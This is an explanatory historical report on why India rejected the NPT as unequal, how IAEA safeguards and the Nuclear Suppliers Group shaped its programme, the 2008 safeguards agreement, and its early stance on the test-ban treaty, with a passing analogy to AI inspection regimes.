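# India's rejection of unequal nuclear treaties and its 2008 safeguards agreement

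## Nuclear inspections, the NPT and India's programme before 2005

India has nuclear weapons and a sizeable nuclear power industry but has never joined the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of such weapons. Because it stayed out, it lost most of its access to foreign reactors and fuel. On 1 August 2008, the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, approved an agreement under which India opened certain facilities to inspectors. India chose the facilities and excluded its weapons work. In return, other states resumed nuclear trade with it. A similar problem could arise over AI if the leading powers agreed on inspections and other countries refused to join on terms they thought unequal.

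India's room to choose came partly from physics and partly from the way the treaty and its inspections work.

### From uranium to plutonium

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. According to the National Academies, 0.715 per cent by weight is uranium-235, which splits readily and can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. When uranium-235 atoms split in a reactor, they release neutrons. Some of these split more atoms, while uranium-238 absorbs others and turns, in a few steps, into plutonium-239. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but any reactor, whatever its purpose, produces some if its fuel contains uranium-238.

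Plutonium in used fuel is hard to use because the fuel rods are intensely radioactive. Reprocessing extracts it chemically. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004), operators move the rods in heavy lead casks to a special plant, where they work behind thick walls and shielding to dissolve the rods in nitric acid and separate the plutonium from the solution. The separated plutonium can be used in new reactor fuel or in a warhead.

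The Indian physicist Rajaraman defines weapon-grade plutonium as more than 90 per cent plutonium-239 and less than 7 per cent plutonium-240. Plutonium-240 builds up the longer the fuel stays in the reactor, and it splits spontaneously, which can set a bomb off too early and make it fizzle. A state that wants good weapon material therefore removes the fuel early and wastes much of its energy. A power company leaves the fuel in longer, and heavy-water power reactors of the Canadian type normally draw about 6,700 megawatt-days of heat from each tonne. Rajaraman adds that plutonium from ordinary power reactors is still usable in a weapon in principle, though it is hotter and harder to handle.

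An inspector therefore learns little from looking at the equipment, because the same reactor can serve either purpose, depending on its refuelling schedule, and the same reprocessing plant can take fuel from both uses. The inspector needs to know how much material went in, how long it stayed and where it went next. Safeguards, the IAEA's word for its accounting, monitoring and inspection, depend on records of this kind.

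The reactor and the reprocessing plant also depend on many supporting facilities. The Carnegie Endowment's list of what a state needs to make plutonium independently from natural uranium includes uranium deposits, a mine, a mill, purification and fuel fabrication facilities, and a plant to produce heavy water or graphite. A country that only wanted electricity from the same type of reactor would need most of these too. When India divided its facilities into civilian and non-civilian ones, very little on the list was inherently one or the other.

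### The NPT's two classes of state

Article IX.3 of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published online by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China qualify. The treaty counts every other country as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it later builds a bomb.

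In Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states make them, but they do not promise to stop making their own. In Article II, the other states promise not to receive or manufacture nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", a phrase that includes explosives for civil engineering. Article III.1 requires these states, but not the five, to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities.

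Article III.2 bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for making or processing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. The clause affects India, which never signed the treaty, because India counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty and nearly all its possible suppliers eventually became parties.

Articles IV and VI of the treaty set out what the non-nuclear-weapon states get in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and asks all parties to facilitate the exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline for achieving these goals and provides no inspectors to check progress, whereas the duties in Articles II and III took effect at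 once and came with inspections.

The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. India's first explosion came in 1974, so it could have joined only by giving up its weapons. Moving the cut-off would have been close to impossible, because under Article VIII an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states. India had objected to the treaty as unequal before its 1974 explosion. It was one of 21 states, including France and Brazil, that abstained in the 1968 United Nations vote, according to the roll reproduced by the IAEA.

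### Three kinds of safeguards

The IAEA was already carrying out inspections before the NPT. Liou's *Legally bound* explains that its safeguards then applied only to material, facilities and equipment named in an agreement. The NPT required much wider safeguards, and in 1971 the IAEA's Board approved a standard text for the new agreements. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA inspections, but all five have voluntarily accepted some. The IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* sets out which states have which kind of agreement today.

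| Kind | Which states | What it covers | Who decides what is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-specific (older model, known as INFCIRC/66) | India, Israel, Pakistan | Only the material, facilities and equipment named in the agreement | The state and the IAEA, item by item |
| Full-scope, or "comprehensive" (INFCIRC/153) | Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT or in regional nuclear-weapon-free zones; 182 states in May 2023 | All nuclear material in all peaceful activities | Nobody: the treaty covers everything |
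| Voluntary offer | The five nuclear-weapon states | Material in some civilian facilities | The state offers a list and the IAEA selects from it |

The significance of a favourable inspection report depends on the kind of safeguards agreement. For 2024 the IAEA concluded that the items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan "remained in peaceful activities". That conclusion does not cover the countries' other nuclear facilities, which the agreements give the IAEA no mandate to inspect. A state with full-scope safeguards is supposed to have no nuclear facilities outside them. Since 1997 many of these states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors short-notice access to any building on a nuclear site, and access to research that involves no nuclear material.

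Under their voluntary offers, the five nuclear-weapon states had been choosing which of their facilities inspectors could enter for years before India did. Their agreements also allow them to withdraw material from safeguards under stated conditions. An item-specific agreement is stricter on this point, because the state undertakes not to use the named items for any military purpose.

### India's three stages

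India's nuclear power plan is built around thorium because the country's uranium is low grade, while its coastal sands hold a great deal of thorium. Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction itself, but it turns into a usable fuel, uranium-233, when it absorbs neutrons. In 1954 the physicist Homi Bhabha proposed a three-step plan for using the thorium, and the Press Information Bureau's *Nuclear Energy Technology in India* (2026), a government factsheet, still presents those steps as the core of national policy.

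In the first stage, heavy-water reactors burn natural uranium. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and absorbs few neutrons, so these reactors don't need enrichment, the costly process of raising the share of uranium-235. India reprocesses the used fuel to recover plutonium, which fuels the fast breeder reactors of the second stage. A breeder has a core of mixed plutonium and uranium inside a blanket of natural uranium, and it makes slightly more plutonium than it consumes. It can also turn thorium into uranium-233, which would fuel the third-stage reactors.

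Progress has been slow. The 500-megawatt prototype breeder at Kalpakkam, on the south-eastern coast, first sustained a chain reaction in April 2026, 72 years after Bhabha's proposal, and the Indian government dates the start of the second stage from then. Progress has been slow elsewhere too. As of 2021, no country had developed a breeder suitable for commercial use, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021).

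The plan gives India a civilian reason to separate plutonium by the tonne. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* estimates that India has 9.9 tonnes, give or take 5.3, of plutonium separated from uninspected power reactors, and about 0.7 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium. The panel treats the larger stock as a reserve that is not directly available for weapons, though a sceptic could object that it might still be used for them.

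Sarkar (2022) argues in *Ploughshares and Swords* that the founders of India's nuclear programme intended this overlap between civilian and military work. On her account, they wanted "freedom of action", bought several types of reactor from several countries, and deliberately kept it unclear which parts of the programme were civilian and which military. Jawaharlal Nehru, soon to be prime minister, had told Indian scientists in January 1947 that atomic energy might serve peace or war and that India would develop it to the fullest. If Sarkar is right, India's 2006 separation of its civilian and military facilities divided a programme that earlier leaders had taken care to keep whole.

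### Foreign reactors, and inspectors with them

India had foreign help with its nuclear programme, though its governments like to describe the programme as self-reliant. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) rejects that description, and the record supports the essay. Foreign help went into the first research reactor, Apsara, which started up in 1956; the heavy-water reactors that now provide most of India's nuclear power; and the reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Mumbai.

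The second research reactor, CIRUS (Canada-India Reactor with US heavy water), matters most for what followed. Canada supplied the reactor and the United States provided the heavy water. The Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones* dates its start to 1960 and the first extraction of plutonium from its fuel, at Trombay, to 1964. IAEA inspectors did not monitor CIRUS, but India had assured the supplier countries that it would use the reactor for peaceful purposes.

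Suppliers asked for more when they provided large power stations. The United States supplied two reactors at Tarapur and Canada two in Rajasthan, all under item-specific safeguards. The practice continued, and the IAEA's register of its treaties with India lists an agreement with Canada and India in 1971, one for Soviet heavy water in 1977, one for a Soviet power station in 1988 and one for French nuclear material in 1989. Each agreement arose from an import, and inspectors monitored what the supplier had sold.

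India had almost four decades of experience with inspectors before its 2008 safeguards agreement, and it had never accepted that they should inspect all its nuclear facilities.

### The 1974 explosion and the suppliers' response

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device underground. Observer Research Foundation's *India's responsible nuclear exceptionalism towards effective export controls* recounts that the plutonium came from the CIRUS reactor. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The description was less strange then than it sounds now, since the NPT has an article on the peaceful uses of such explosions, and India, as a non-party, had broken no promise under the treaty. Few supplier governments were persuaded, because a "peaceful" device is physically much the same as a bomb and the reactor had come to India as civilian aid.

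Despite the suppliers' fears, India did not go on to build an arsenal straight away. Sarkar, in *India's Nuclear Limbo and the Fatalism of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime, 1974–1983*, argues that this restraint, which she traces at least until India began a guided-missile programme in 1983, contradicted the assumption that any state able to make nuclear weapons will make them. But the suppliers had to set rules for other buyers too, and they saw the Indian case as proof that a civilian reactor could produce the material for a nuclear explosive.

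In 1971 several suppliers inside the NPT had already formed the Zangger Committee, which drew up a "trigger list" of goods whose export to states outside the treaty would require safeguards. But France, a major seller, was not then a party to the NPT. After India's 1974 explosion, the US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, authorised secret talks to create a wider group (National Security Archive, *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*). France had misgivings but joined after Kissinger gave it assurances. Seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). According to the NSG's *Why was the NSG created?*, the 1974 explosion prompted its creation.

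The Nuclear Suppliers Group's first guidelines, published by the IAEA in 1978, required safeguards on the goods that members exported. The United States had hoped to make full-scope safeguards a condition of sale, but the group could not agree on this. This helped India, which could still buy a reactor if it accepted inspections of that reactor alone. The Soviet and French deals of the late 1980s were on these terms. India also benefited from the suppliers' neglect. According to the group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?*, they held no regular meetings between 1978 and 1991.

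NSG members returned to the question after the Gulf War of 1991, when the world learned how far Iraq, a party to the NPT, had gone towards a bomb. In 1992 they adopted the full-scope condition, under which they would sell reactors, fuel or the main nuclear equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material.

After the change, India could no longer satisfy a supplier by opening only the imported reactor to inspection. It would have had to open all its nuclear facilities, which meant giving up its weapons option. Some trade continued because the rule exempted contracts from before 1992 and allowed an exception for safety. New trade largely stopped, and India had to fuel most of its reactors with low-grade uranium from its own mines.

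### Timeline, 1968–2009

- **1 July 1968:** The NPT opens for signature. India does not sign.
- **5 March 1970:** The NPT enters into force.
- **30 September 1971:** India, Canada and the IAEA sign an item-specific safeguards agreement.
- **18 May 1974:** India explodes a nuclear device.
- **1975:** The suppliers hold their first meeting in London.
- **1978:** The IAEA publishes the first NSG guidelines.
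- **1992:** The NSG makes full-scope safeguards a condition of supply.
- **11 May 1995:** The parties to the NPT extend it indefinitely.
- **1996:** India refuses the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions.
- **May 1998:** India tests nuclear weapons, and Pakistan follows within weeks.
- **July 2005:** India and the United States announce in a joint statement that they intend to resume civilian nuclear cooperation.
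- **March 2006:** India presents its Separation Plan, which divides its facilities into civilian ones and the rest. Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006), in *Fissile Materials in South Asia*, examine the concern that it leaves room for a rapid growth in weapon material.
- **1 August 2008:** The IAEA's Board approves India's safeguards agreement.
- **6 September 2008:** The NSG exempts India from the full-scope condition.
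- **2 February 2009:** India and the IAEA sign the safeguards agreement.
- **11 May 2009:** The agreement enters into force.

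## India's case against the NPT

Indian diplomats had helped to write the standard for a nonproliferation treaty, and they argued that the NPT fell short of it. India rejected the NPT for this reason, not because it opposed limits on the spread of nuclear weapons.

India judged the NPT by a standard that came out of talks in Geneva at the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. In 1965 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a draft treaty that would have placed heavy obligations on states without nuclear weapons and light ones on states with them. India and other non-aligned members of the committee wanted a more balanced treaty. Their joint memorandum listed five principles, according to Kumar's *NPT@50* (2020), an Indian analyst's study of the government's archives. The UN General Assembly accepted the principles in Resolution 2028 on 19 November 1965. In the UN debate,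 the delegate of Cyprus remarked that they drew on American and Soviet sources as well as non-aligned ones, so India had some right to hold the superpowers to them.

### Testing the treaty against Resolution 2028

| Principle | What the 1968 treaty provides | India's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No loopholes that let nuclear or non-nuclear powers proliferate | A ban on new nuclear-weapon states, and no limit on the arsenals of the existing five | Fails |
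| An acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations | A ban and inspections for one class, a duty to negotiate for the other | Fails |
| A step towards general disarmament, and nuclear disarmament in particular | Article VI, with no deadline | Fails |
| Workable provisions to make the treaty effective | Inspectors for the ban, none for disarmament | Fails |
| No harm to regional treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of an area | Article VII, which preserves the right to make them | No complaint |

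India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, went through the first four principles in Geneva on 28 September 1967, after the superpowers had produced a joint draft. His speech, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967), depends heavily on the meaning of "proliferate". Most delegates used the word for the spread of weapons to new countries. Trivedi also used it for the growth of existing arsenals, which diplomats call vertical proliferation, and he thought this growth caused the spread.

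Trivedi's argument had some historical support. In the 1950s British and French delegates had said that the only way to keep more countries from getting the bomb was for the existing nuclear powers to stop making it. Until recently the United States had proposed halting production of weapon material as a first step. None of the nuclear powers stopped, and more countries tested weapons, most recently China in 1964. Trivedi's colleagues replied that a halt might be the right answer but that the nuclear powers would never agree to it, so the committee should be realistic. Trivedi said that, if so, it was equally unrealistic to expect enthusiasm from the countries that those weapons threatened.

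He was blunter about balance, saying that the draft offered "a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other". He also found a gap in Article I, which did not forbid nuclear-weapon states from helping each other make nuclear weapons. He supposed this might be a drafting error, but the final treaty has the same gap.

India still talked in 1967 as if a better text could win its signature. Trivedi said that the draft would not be too difficult to repair. The foreign minister, M. C. Chagla, said that India would be willing to sign a balanced document that followed the UN resolution, according to a summary in Nonproarchive's *Pages 175-176 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3* (2023). And India did not want paying for its restraint. Its delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that year that nobody was asking for compensation or a quid pro quo; balance meant matching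 duties. (Four decades later India would accept a quid pro quo.)

India's test was weakest on the point where Trivedi spent most effort, the demand that the treaty stop vertical proliferation, meaning further weapons production by the five nuclear powers. Azim Husain, another of India's negotiators, conceded this in a top-secret paper for the prime minister, *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'* (Husain, 1968). He reported that most countries did not share India's reading of the UN resolutions, and that even Romania and Brazil, the treaty's keenest opponents, had proposed no amendment to stop vertical proliferation. He called India's own stand on the point "purely tactical". But he thought the link with disarmament did fall within the treaty's scope, and that its drafters knew this was their weak spot. By his assessment, India could fairly complain that Article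 VI was too weak, but not that a treaty against the spread of weapons had to halt production by the five.

### Indira Gandhi's statement

The government had not made its intentions clear at home. On 3 April 1968, an opposition member complained in the lower house that the government seemed to have no policy on the treaty at all (Parliament of India, 1968). Prime Minister Indira Gandhi spoke in the same foreign affairs debate two days later.

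In 1995 the foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, quoted Gandhi in a parliamentary debate, printed as the Rajya Sabha's *Need of Having a National Consensus for India's Nuclear Policy*. She had said that the treaty as it stood did not fully conform to Resolution 2028. India would keep working for disarmament, she said, because only disarmament would end the discrimination and restore equality between nations. She added that India did not propose to make nuclear weapons and would base its decision on the best interest of the country and of world peace.

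Indira Gandhi also told parliament that India was refusing to sign the NPT out of "enlightened self-interest and considerations of national security" (quoted in Paul, 1998, *The systemic bases of India's challenge to the global nuclear order*). The nuclear powers insisted on their right to make more weapons while asking everyone else to give up weapons for their own defence. Her statement counts against the accusation that India hides its interests behind its principles, because she presented both to parliament.

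### What "discriminatory" meant

Indian speakers called the NPT "discriminatory" to make three complaints, about status, disarmament and inspection, which call for different remedies.

The status complaint concerns the treaty's cut-off date, which put China among the nuclear-weapon states and left India out. Weiss (2010), in *India and the NPT*, thinks that India's position probably hardened once this rule became clear. No redrafting could have met the complaint. India had not tested a nuclear device by 1968, so no past date would have helped it, and a future date would have encouraged states to test before the deadline. Paul faults the treaty for giving rising powers no route to nuclear status. Such a route would have been fairer to them, but it would also have given each of them a reason to build a bomb, undermining the treaty's purpose. As Gandhi said, equality of status required the five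 nuclear-weapon states to disarm.

The disarmament complaint was different, because a better text could have gone a long way to meet it. Husain listed the proposals then in circulation:

- Italy, Romania, Spain and West Germany wanted an automatic review conference every five years.
- Burma wanted failure to disarm within a reasonable period to count as a ground for leaving the treaty.
- Romania wanted the parties to meet and consider action if no specific disarmament measure followed within five years.
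- West Germany and Brazil wanted Article VI to name the steps expected, among them an end to underground tests, a halt to the production of weapon material and a freeze on missiles and bombers.
- Spain wanted the treaty to last only 20 years.

The NPT would have been a different bargain if Article VI had named steps and a date, and if the treaty had lapsed when the five nuclear-weapon states ignored that article. The superpowers agreed to a first term of 25 years and the possibility of reviews every five years, but not to named steps or dates. When India explained its abstention at the United Nations, it called the duty to disarm an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it" (quoted in Kumar).

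The complaint about inspections was in principle the easiest to remedy, by applying Article III to every country. Switzerland, West Germany, Spain, Romania and Burma suggested this, partly because they feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The United States and Britain offered to open their peaceful nuclear installations to inspection, with exceptions for national security, but the Soviet Union refused any such inspections.

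Husain thought the American and British offer was close to worthless. He wrote that a state with a weapons programme can hide anything inside it, so inspectors of its power stations learn little that matters. That seems right, so inspections would have been equal mainly in form as long as the treaty let five states keep weapons. The argument is also awkward for India, which in 2008 opened its civilian facilities to inspectors and kept its weapons work closed.

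In 1968 India also objected to the treaty's terms on peaceful nuclear explosions, though it later stopped pressing the point. The treaty offered other states only the use of the nuclear powers' own explosives. According to Kumar, Husain denounced this in Geneva as "atomic apartheid". In his secret note, Husain conceded that the distinction between peaceful and military explosives had no scientific basis and that only Brazil supported India.

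### Why other states wanted an unequal treaty

Most governments could see that the treaty was unequal but wanted it anyway. The General Assembly endorsed it on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4. Shortly before, Finland's delegate had told a United Nations committee that nearly five weeks of debate among more than seventy delegations had confirmed "nearly unanimous support" for the treaty's main purpose. Sweden was non-aligned, had signed the 1965 memorandum with India, and had nuclear research advanced enough to worry others. Yet even its delegate joined those in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament who greeted the complete draft with "relief and satisfaction".

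The reasoning behind this goes back to Ireland, which began sponsoring UN resolutions on the subject in 1958. As Weiss recounts, the Irish argued that more nuclear states would increase tension and make disarmament harder. For a country that has no bomb and does not much want one, another thousand American or Soviet warheads hardly matter, but a neighbour's first warhead matters a great deal. Under the NPT, such a country promised not to acquire the bomb in return for the same promise from its neighbours, which inspectors would check. The treaty gave the five nuclear powers a special status, but it treated all other members equally, and most countries' main rivals were among those other members.

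Under the NPT, India would have given up the option of nuclear weapons and got very little from its neighbours in exchange. China had the bomb and was one of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognised, and Pakistan stayed outside the treaty. The argument that the NPT makes its members safer can therefore be sound for most of them and still fail for India.

Trivedi had predicted that the bomb would go on spreading unless the existing powers stopped making it. They did not stop, and the combined American and Soviet stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, but only a handful of countries have acquired the bomb since 1968. Paul notes that after the Cold War the treaty gained Brazil and Argentina, which had kept a weapons option for two decades; South Africa, which had built seven devices; and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which had inherited Soviet weapons. The Stimson Center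 (2018) counted only five countries outside the treaty: India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan.

Inder Kumar Gujral, a former diplomat who later became prime minister, denied in the Rajya Sabha in 1995 that the treaty's near-universal membership showed its terms were fair. He said the 178 members had not joined freely, and that there had been pressure, cajoling and temptation. He had a point, and the Stimson Center also describes persuasion and coercion by the United States. But pressure alone probably does not explain 178 signatures, including Sweden's. The size of the membership is decent evidence that most states thought they were safer inside the treaty, but weaker evidence of whether they thought it just.

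### From the 1995 extension to "nuclear apartheid"

In May 1995 the NPT's 25-year term ran out, and its parties had to decide whether to continue it. This was the non-nuclear members' one chance to demand concessions from the five nuclear-weapon states in return for renewal. Some non-aligned members asked for further terms of 25 years, each depending on progress in disarmament, but the conference extended the treaty indefinitely and without conditions. Paul attributes the outcome largely to pressure from the United States and its allies.

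The 1995 decision to extend the NPT indefinitely made India's old grievance worse. Gandhi had objected to the treaty "in its present form", which suggested that its terms might change. After 1995, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states could keep their status without the treaty coming up for renewal again. India was not a party to the treaty, so it had no vote on the extension, and it had not sent an observer.

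Mukherjee gave the government's response in the Rajya Sabha debate of 17 May. He said the treaty was flawed because it legitimised five countries' nuclear weapons and let them go on improving their arsenals. He recalled that India had offered an alternative. In 1988 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi had presented a plan to eliminate all nuclear weapons by 2010, and in 1992 Prime Minister Narasimha Rao had asked for the deadline to be brought forward to the end of the century. India would accept no one-sided restrictions on its programme, which Mukherjee described as exclusively peaceful.

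That description is hard to believe. Paul cites reports that Indian governments had kept a bomb and a test site ready since 1988. Rao's government nearly carried out a nuclear test in December 1995, seven months after Mukherjee spoke, but stopped when the American ambassador produced satellite photographs of the preparations. Some members of parliament were franker than the minister. In his maiden speech, Gopalrao Patil accepted the whole case against discrimination and concluded that India should stop holding back and build atomic and hydrogen bombs.

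A few months after India's nuclear tests in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Vajpayee, set out the case for American readers in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998). He started from the old premise that all countries' security interests are equally legitimate, so either everyone should disarm or everyone should have equal security. He asked why nuclear deterrence would not work for India if it keeps the peace for Western countries, as their refusal to disarm suggests they believe it does. He used "apartheid" to describe both the privileged status of the treaty's five recognized nuclear powers and the unequal reach of nuclear protection. Because the United States also protected its allies with its nuclear weapons, countries from Vancouver to Vladivostok enjoyed nuclear protection, along with Japan, South Korea and Australasia, while Africa and southern Asia did not.

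He put great weight on the treaty's extension in 1995. He argued that India could have accepted an undeclared nuclear option as long as the world had not formally legitimised nuclear weapons, and that the extension did so. If Paul's reports that the bomb was ready by 1988 are right, this can't be the whole explanation. It may explain why India wanted to test openly, though he also wrote at length in the same article about China's help for Pakistan's nuclear programme, which had nothing to do with the treaty's duration.

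Another problem with Singh's argument is that it applies to countries other than India. If equal security entitles India to the bomb, it also entitles Pakistan, Iran, and any other country with no nuclear protector and a frightening neighbour. Singh accepted that Pakistan was now a nuclear-weapon state, but he did not welcome a world with forty such states. Equality through arming is much harder to offer to every country than the equality Indira Gandhi had asked for, in which nobody had nuclear weapons. Any country could ask for that without contradiction.

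By 2000 Singh was foreign minister, and India's position had changed again. In *Indian Statement on the NPT*, Singh (2000) told parliament on 9 May that India "is a nuclear-weapon state" and could not join the treaty as anything else. He claimed that India already kept the treaty's rules for nuclear-weapon states: it had helped nobody else to get the bomb (Article I), exported nuclear material only under safeguards (Article III), and wanted to negotiate disarmament (Article VI). He still complained that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states had turned a special responsibility into a permanent special right. But by citing its record under these articles, India was asking, at least in part, to be recognized as a nuclear-weapon state, whereas it had earlier demanded that the category be abolished.

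### What officials wrote in private

Critics say India's position kept shifting because the government wanted to preserve its freedom to act and chose whatever principle served that aim at the time.

Kumar bases the argument on three secret papers from April 1968. In the first, Husain advises on how to present a refusal if the government's decision not to sign "continues to remain firm". India should not canvass support or propose amendments, since that might imply a commitment to sign an amended treaty. It should also not offend France, which was staying out too and might sell India nuclear technology. A committee of senior officials then decided that if other states' amendments won support, India should vote for them and explain that they did not go far enough (Husain 1968, *Telegram from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'Non-Proliferation Treaty and Brief Answers'*). P. N. Haksar, the prime minister's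 secretary, kept this advice in his instructions for the UN delegation and added that it was "safe to predict" that the amendments would fall short (Haksar 1968, *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*).

The plans Indian officials made in April 1968 considerably weaken the country's public case. Chagla had said in 1967 that India would sign a balanced text, but the officials planned to call any likely improvement inadequate before they had seen it. India was to vote for the amendments on disarmament, which might have met its best complaint, but still refuse to sign the treaty.

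Kumar goes further than his documents when he claims that India made its decision before the final joint draft reached the Geneva committee in March. Husain's wording shows that there was an earlier decision, but not when it was made, and he also considers in his note what to do if the government changes its mind. Canadian diplomats in New Delhi had been reasonably sure only weeks before that India would eventually sign, according to an American embassy cable published by the National Security Archive. They may have been misled, or the matter may have been less settled than Kumar thinks.

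He also reads the instructions as expressing a wish to keep a weapons option. Haksar wrote that refusal was "not simply a matter of our keeping the so-called options open", which concedes that the option was part of it. But he added that India had as much right to nuclear weapons as anyone and that having them was neither necessary nor desirable. Haksar argued that signing would create a false impression of progress and that abstaining would be a protest. He wrote this in a top-secret paper to a prime minister who didn't need to be persuaded that India looked good in public, so he seems to have believed it, even though he opened by telling the delegation to judge the treaty by India's interests.

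### China and the weapons option

China's nuclear test of October 1964 strongly influenced India's position, as Indian leaders said at the time. India had lost a border war to China two years earlier. According to Paul, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri asked the major powers for a guarantee against nuclear attack, and when he failed to get one he authorised work on a peaceful explosive that could be turned to military use. According to *India Against Ban*, an April 1967 wire report from New Delhi in Papers Past, Indira Gandhi linked her opposition to the treaty with the threat of Chinese atomic blackmail. An Indian official quoted in Dawn the same month said that India could not sign without satisfactory protection.

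Indira Gandhi's secretary, L. K. Jha, toured the major capitals in the spring of 1967 to ask again for security guarantees. According to the record of the Washington talks quoted in Frontline's *The nuclear guarantee episode* (2001), the Indian side called the treaty "not saleable" at home and said it hoped nobody would mistake its reluctance for a secret desire to build a bomb.

A year later officials wanted to say less about China. Husain warned that if the Chinese threat looked like the main reason for refusal, the nuclear powers might remove that reason by offering better guarantees, and Indians who wanted a bomb would gain support. Kumar infers that India had come to prefer no guarantee to one that would limit its choices. The inference is fair, but Husain had other objections to the proposed assurances, which covered only members of the NPT, bound nobody to act, and worked through the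 Security Council, where a veto could block action. He also advised against voting them down, in case India ever needed them.

India's wish to keep the option of building nuclear weapons is documented from well before 1964. Weiss describes a dual-track policy in which India developed the means to make weapons while denouncing the non-proliferation rules as discriminatory and proposing disarmament. In 1960, in front of an American visitor, Nehru asked Homi Bhabha how long it would take to build a bomb. Bhabha said about a year, and Nehru told him not to start until he gave the order. Swaran Singh, as Indira Gandhi's defence minister, rejected a call in parliament for nuclear weapons, but The Hindu reported that he would not rule them out permanently.

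Weiss's most damaging evidence against India's case comes from the 1956 conference that founded the IAEA, twelve years before the NPT. The United States wanted the agency to limit how much plutonium each country could keep for civilian use. India opposed this and got most of what it wanted. It also resisted inspections of natural uranium. So India was guarding its plutonium before any treaty divided states by whether they had tested a nuclear weapon by a set date. But Bhabha also complained at the conference of a world split into atomic "haves" and "have-nots", so India was already appealing to equality.

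Paul sees a broader motive than concern about China. He argues that India is a rising power that the established powers want to keep down, and that its talk of sovereign equality masks its wish to join them. He compares the NPT to the naval treaties between the world wars, which fixed Japan's fleet below those of Britain and the United States and which Japan resented. China's history supports his argument. In the 1960s, China justified its own tests with the same arguments about inequality that India used later. After the established powers accepted China as one of them, it severely criticized India's tests.

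But the timing of India's weapons programme doesn't fit well with Paul's view that India wanted the bomb for its rank. A government with that aim would hardly have tested a device in 1974 and then, as he himself reports, gone without an arsenal until the late 1980s. Paul calls this dithering, and says it ended because Pakistan succeeded in getting the bomb and Rajiv Gandhi's disarmament plan failed. Fear of Pakistan explains that timing better than ambition does, and the failed plan suggests that some Indian leaders did want the alternative they kept proposing.

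### The Chemical Weapons Convention as a test

India's membership in the Chemical Weapons Convention is consistent with its objection to unequal treaties. The convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every member and gives all members the same inspection duties. Singh pointed out in 1998 that India was an original party, and gave its commitment to universal and non-discriminatory disarmament as the reason. India also gave up weapons under the convention, declaring a stock of chemical weapons after it took effect and later destroying them.

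India accepted inspections when it gave up its chemical weapons, so a dislike of inspectors alone does not explain its objection to the NPT. This does not show whether India objects on principle or out of interest, because either motive would have led it to give up chemical weapons. They gave India no standing among the great powers and little protection against a nuclear-armed China, so a government that thought only of its interests would have lost little by giving them up.

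India's response to an unequal treaty that placed no burden on it, or to an equal treaty that denied it the bomb, would better show whether it objected to inequality on principle. Haksar recalls a case close to the first. India refused to sign the peace treaty with Japan after the Second World War because it was "unequal and discriminatory", although no Indian weapons were at stake. This is some evidence of principle, but it is a single case recalled by an interested party. The harder test came in 1996 with the CTBT, which bans nuclear explosions for every member.

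## India's refusal of the nuclear test-ban treaty

The CTBT looked like the equal treaty India had always wanted, and India had been among the first to call for a test ban. On 2 April 1954, a month after an American hydrogen bomb test exposed the crew of a Japanese trawler to radiation, Nehru proposed a "standstill agreement" on testing. *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Mistry, 1998) traces India's support from that speech to 1993, when India joined the United States and more than a hundred other countries in sponsoring the UN resolution that called for negotiations. In 1985, India and five other non-nuclear states had offered to host monitoring arrangements on their own territory.

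Negotiations began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. India's demands grew as the talks went on.

| Issue | India in 1993–94 | India in 1996 | The final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Permanent | Permanent | Permanent, with a right to withdraw |
| Scope | No explosions, however small | No laboratory or subcritical tests either | No explosions, however small |
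| Disarmament | Important, but not a condition | A commitment to eliminate all nuclear weapons within ten years | No date |
| Entry into force | Ratification by a representative group, including "key" countries | Nothing that affects India's right to stay out | Ratification by 44 named states, including India |

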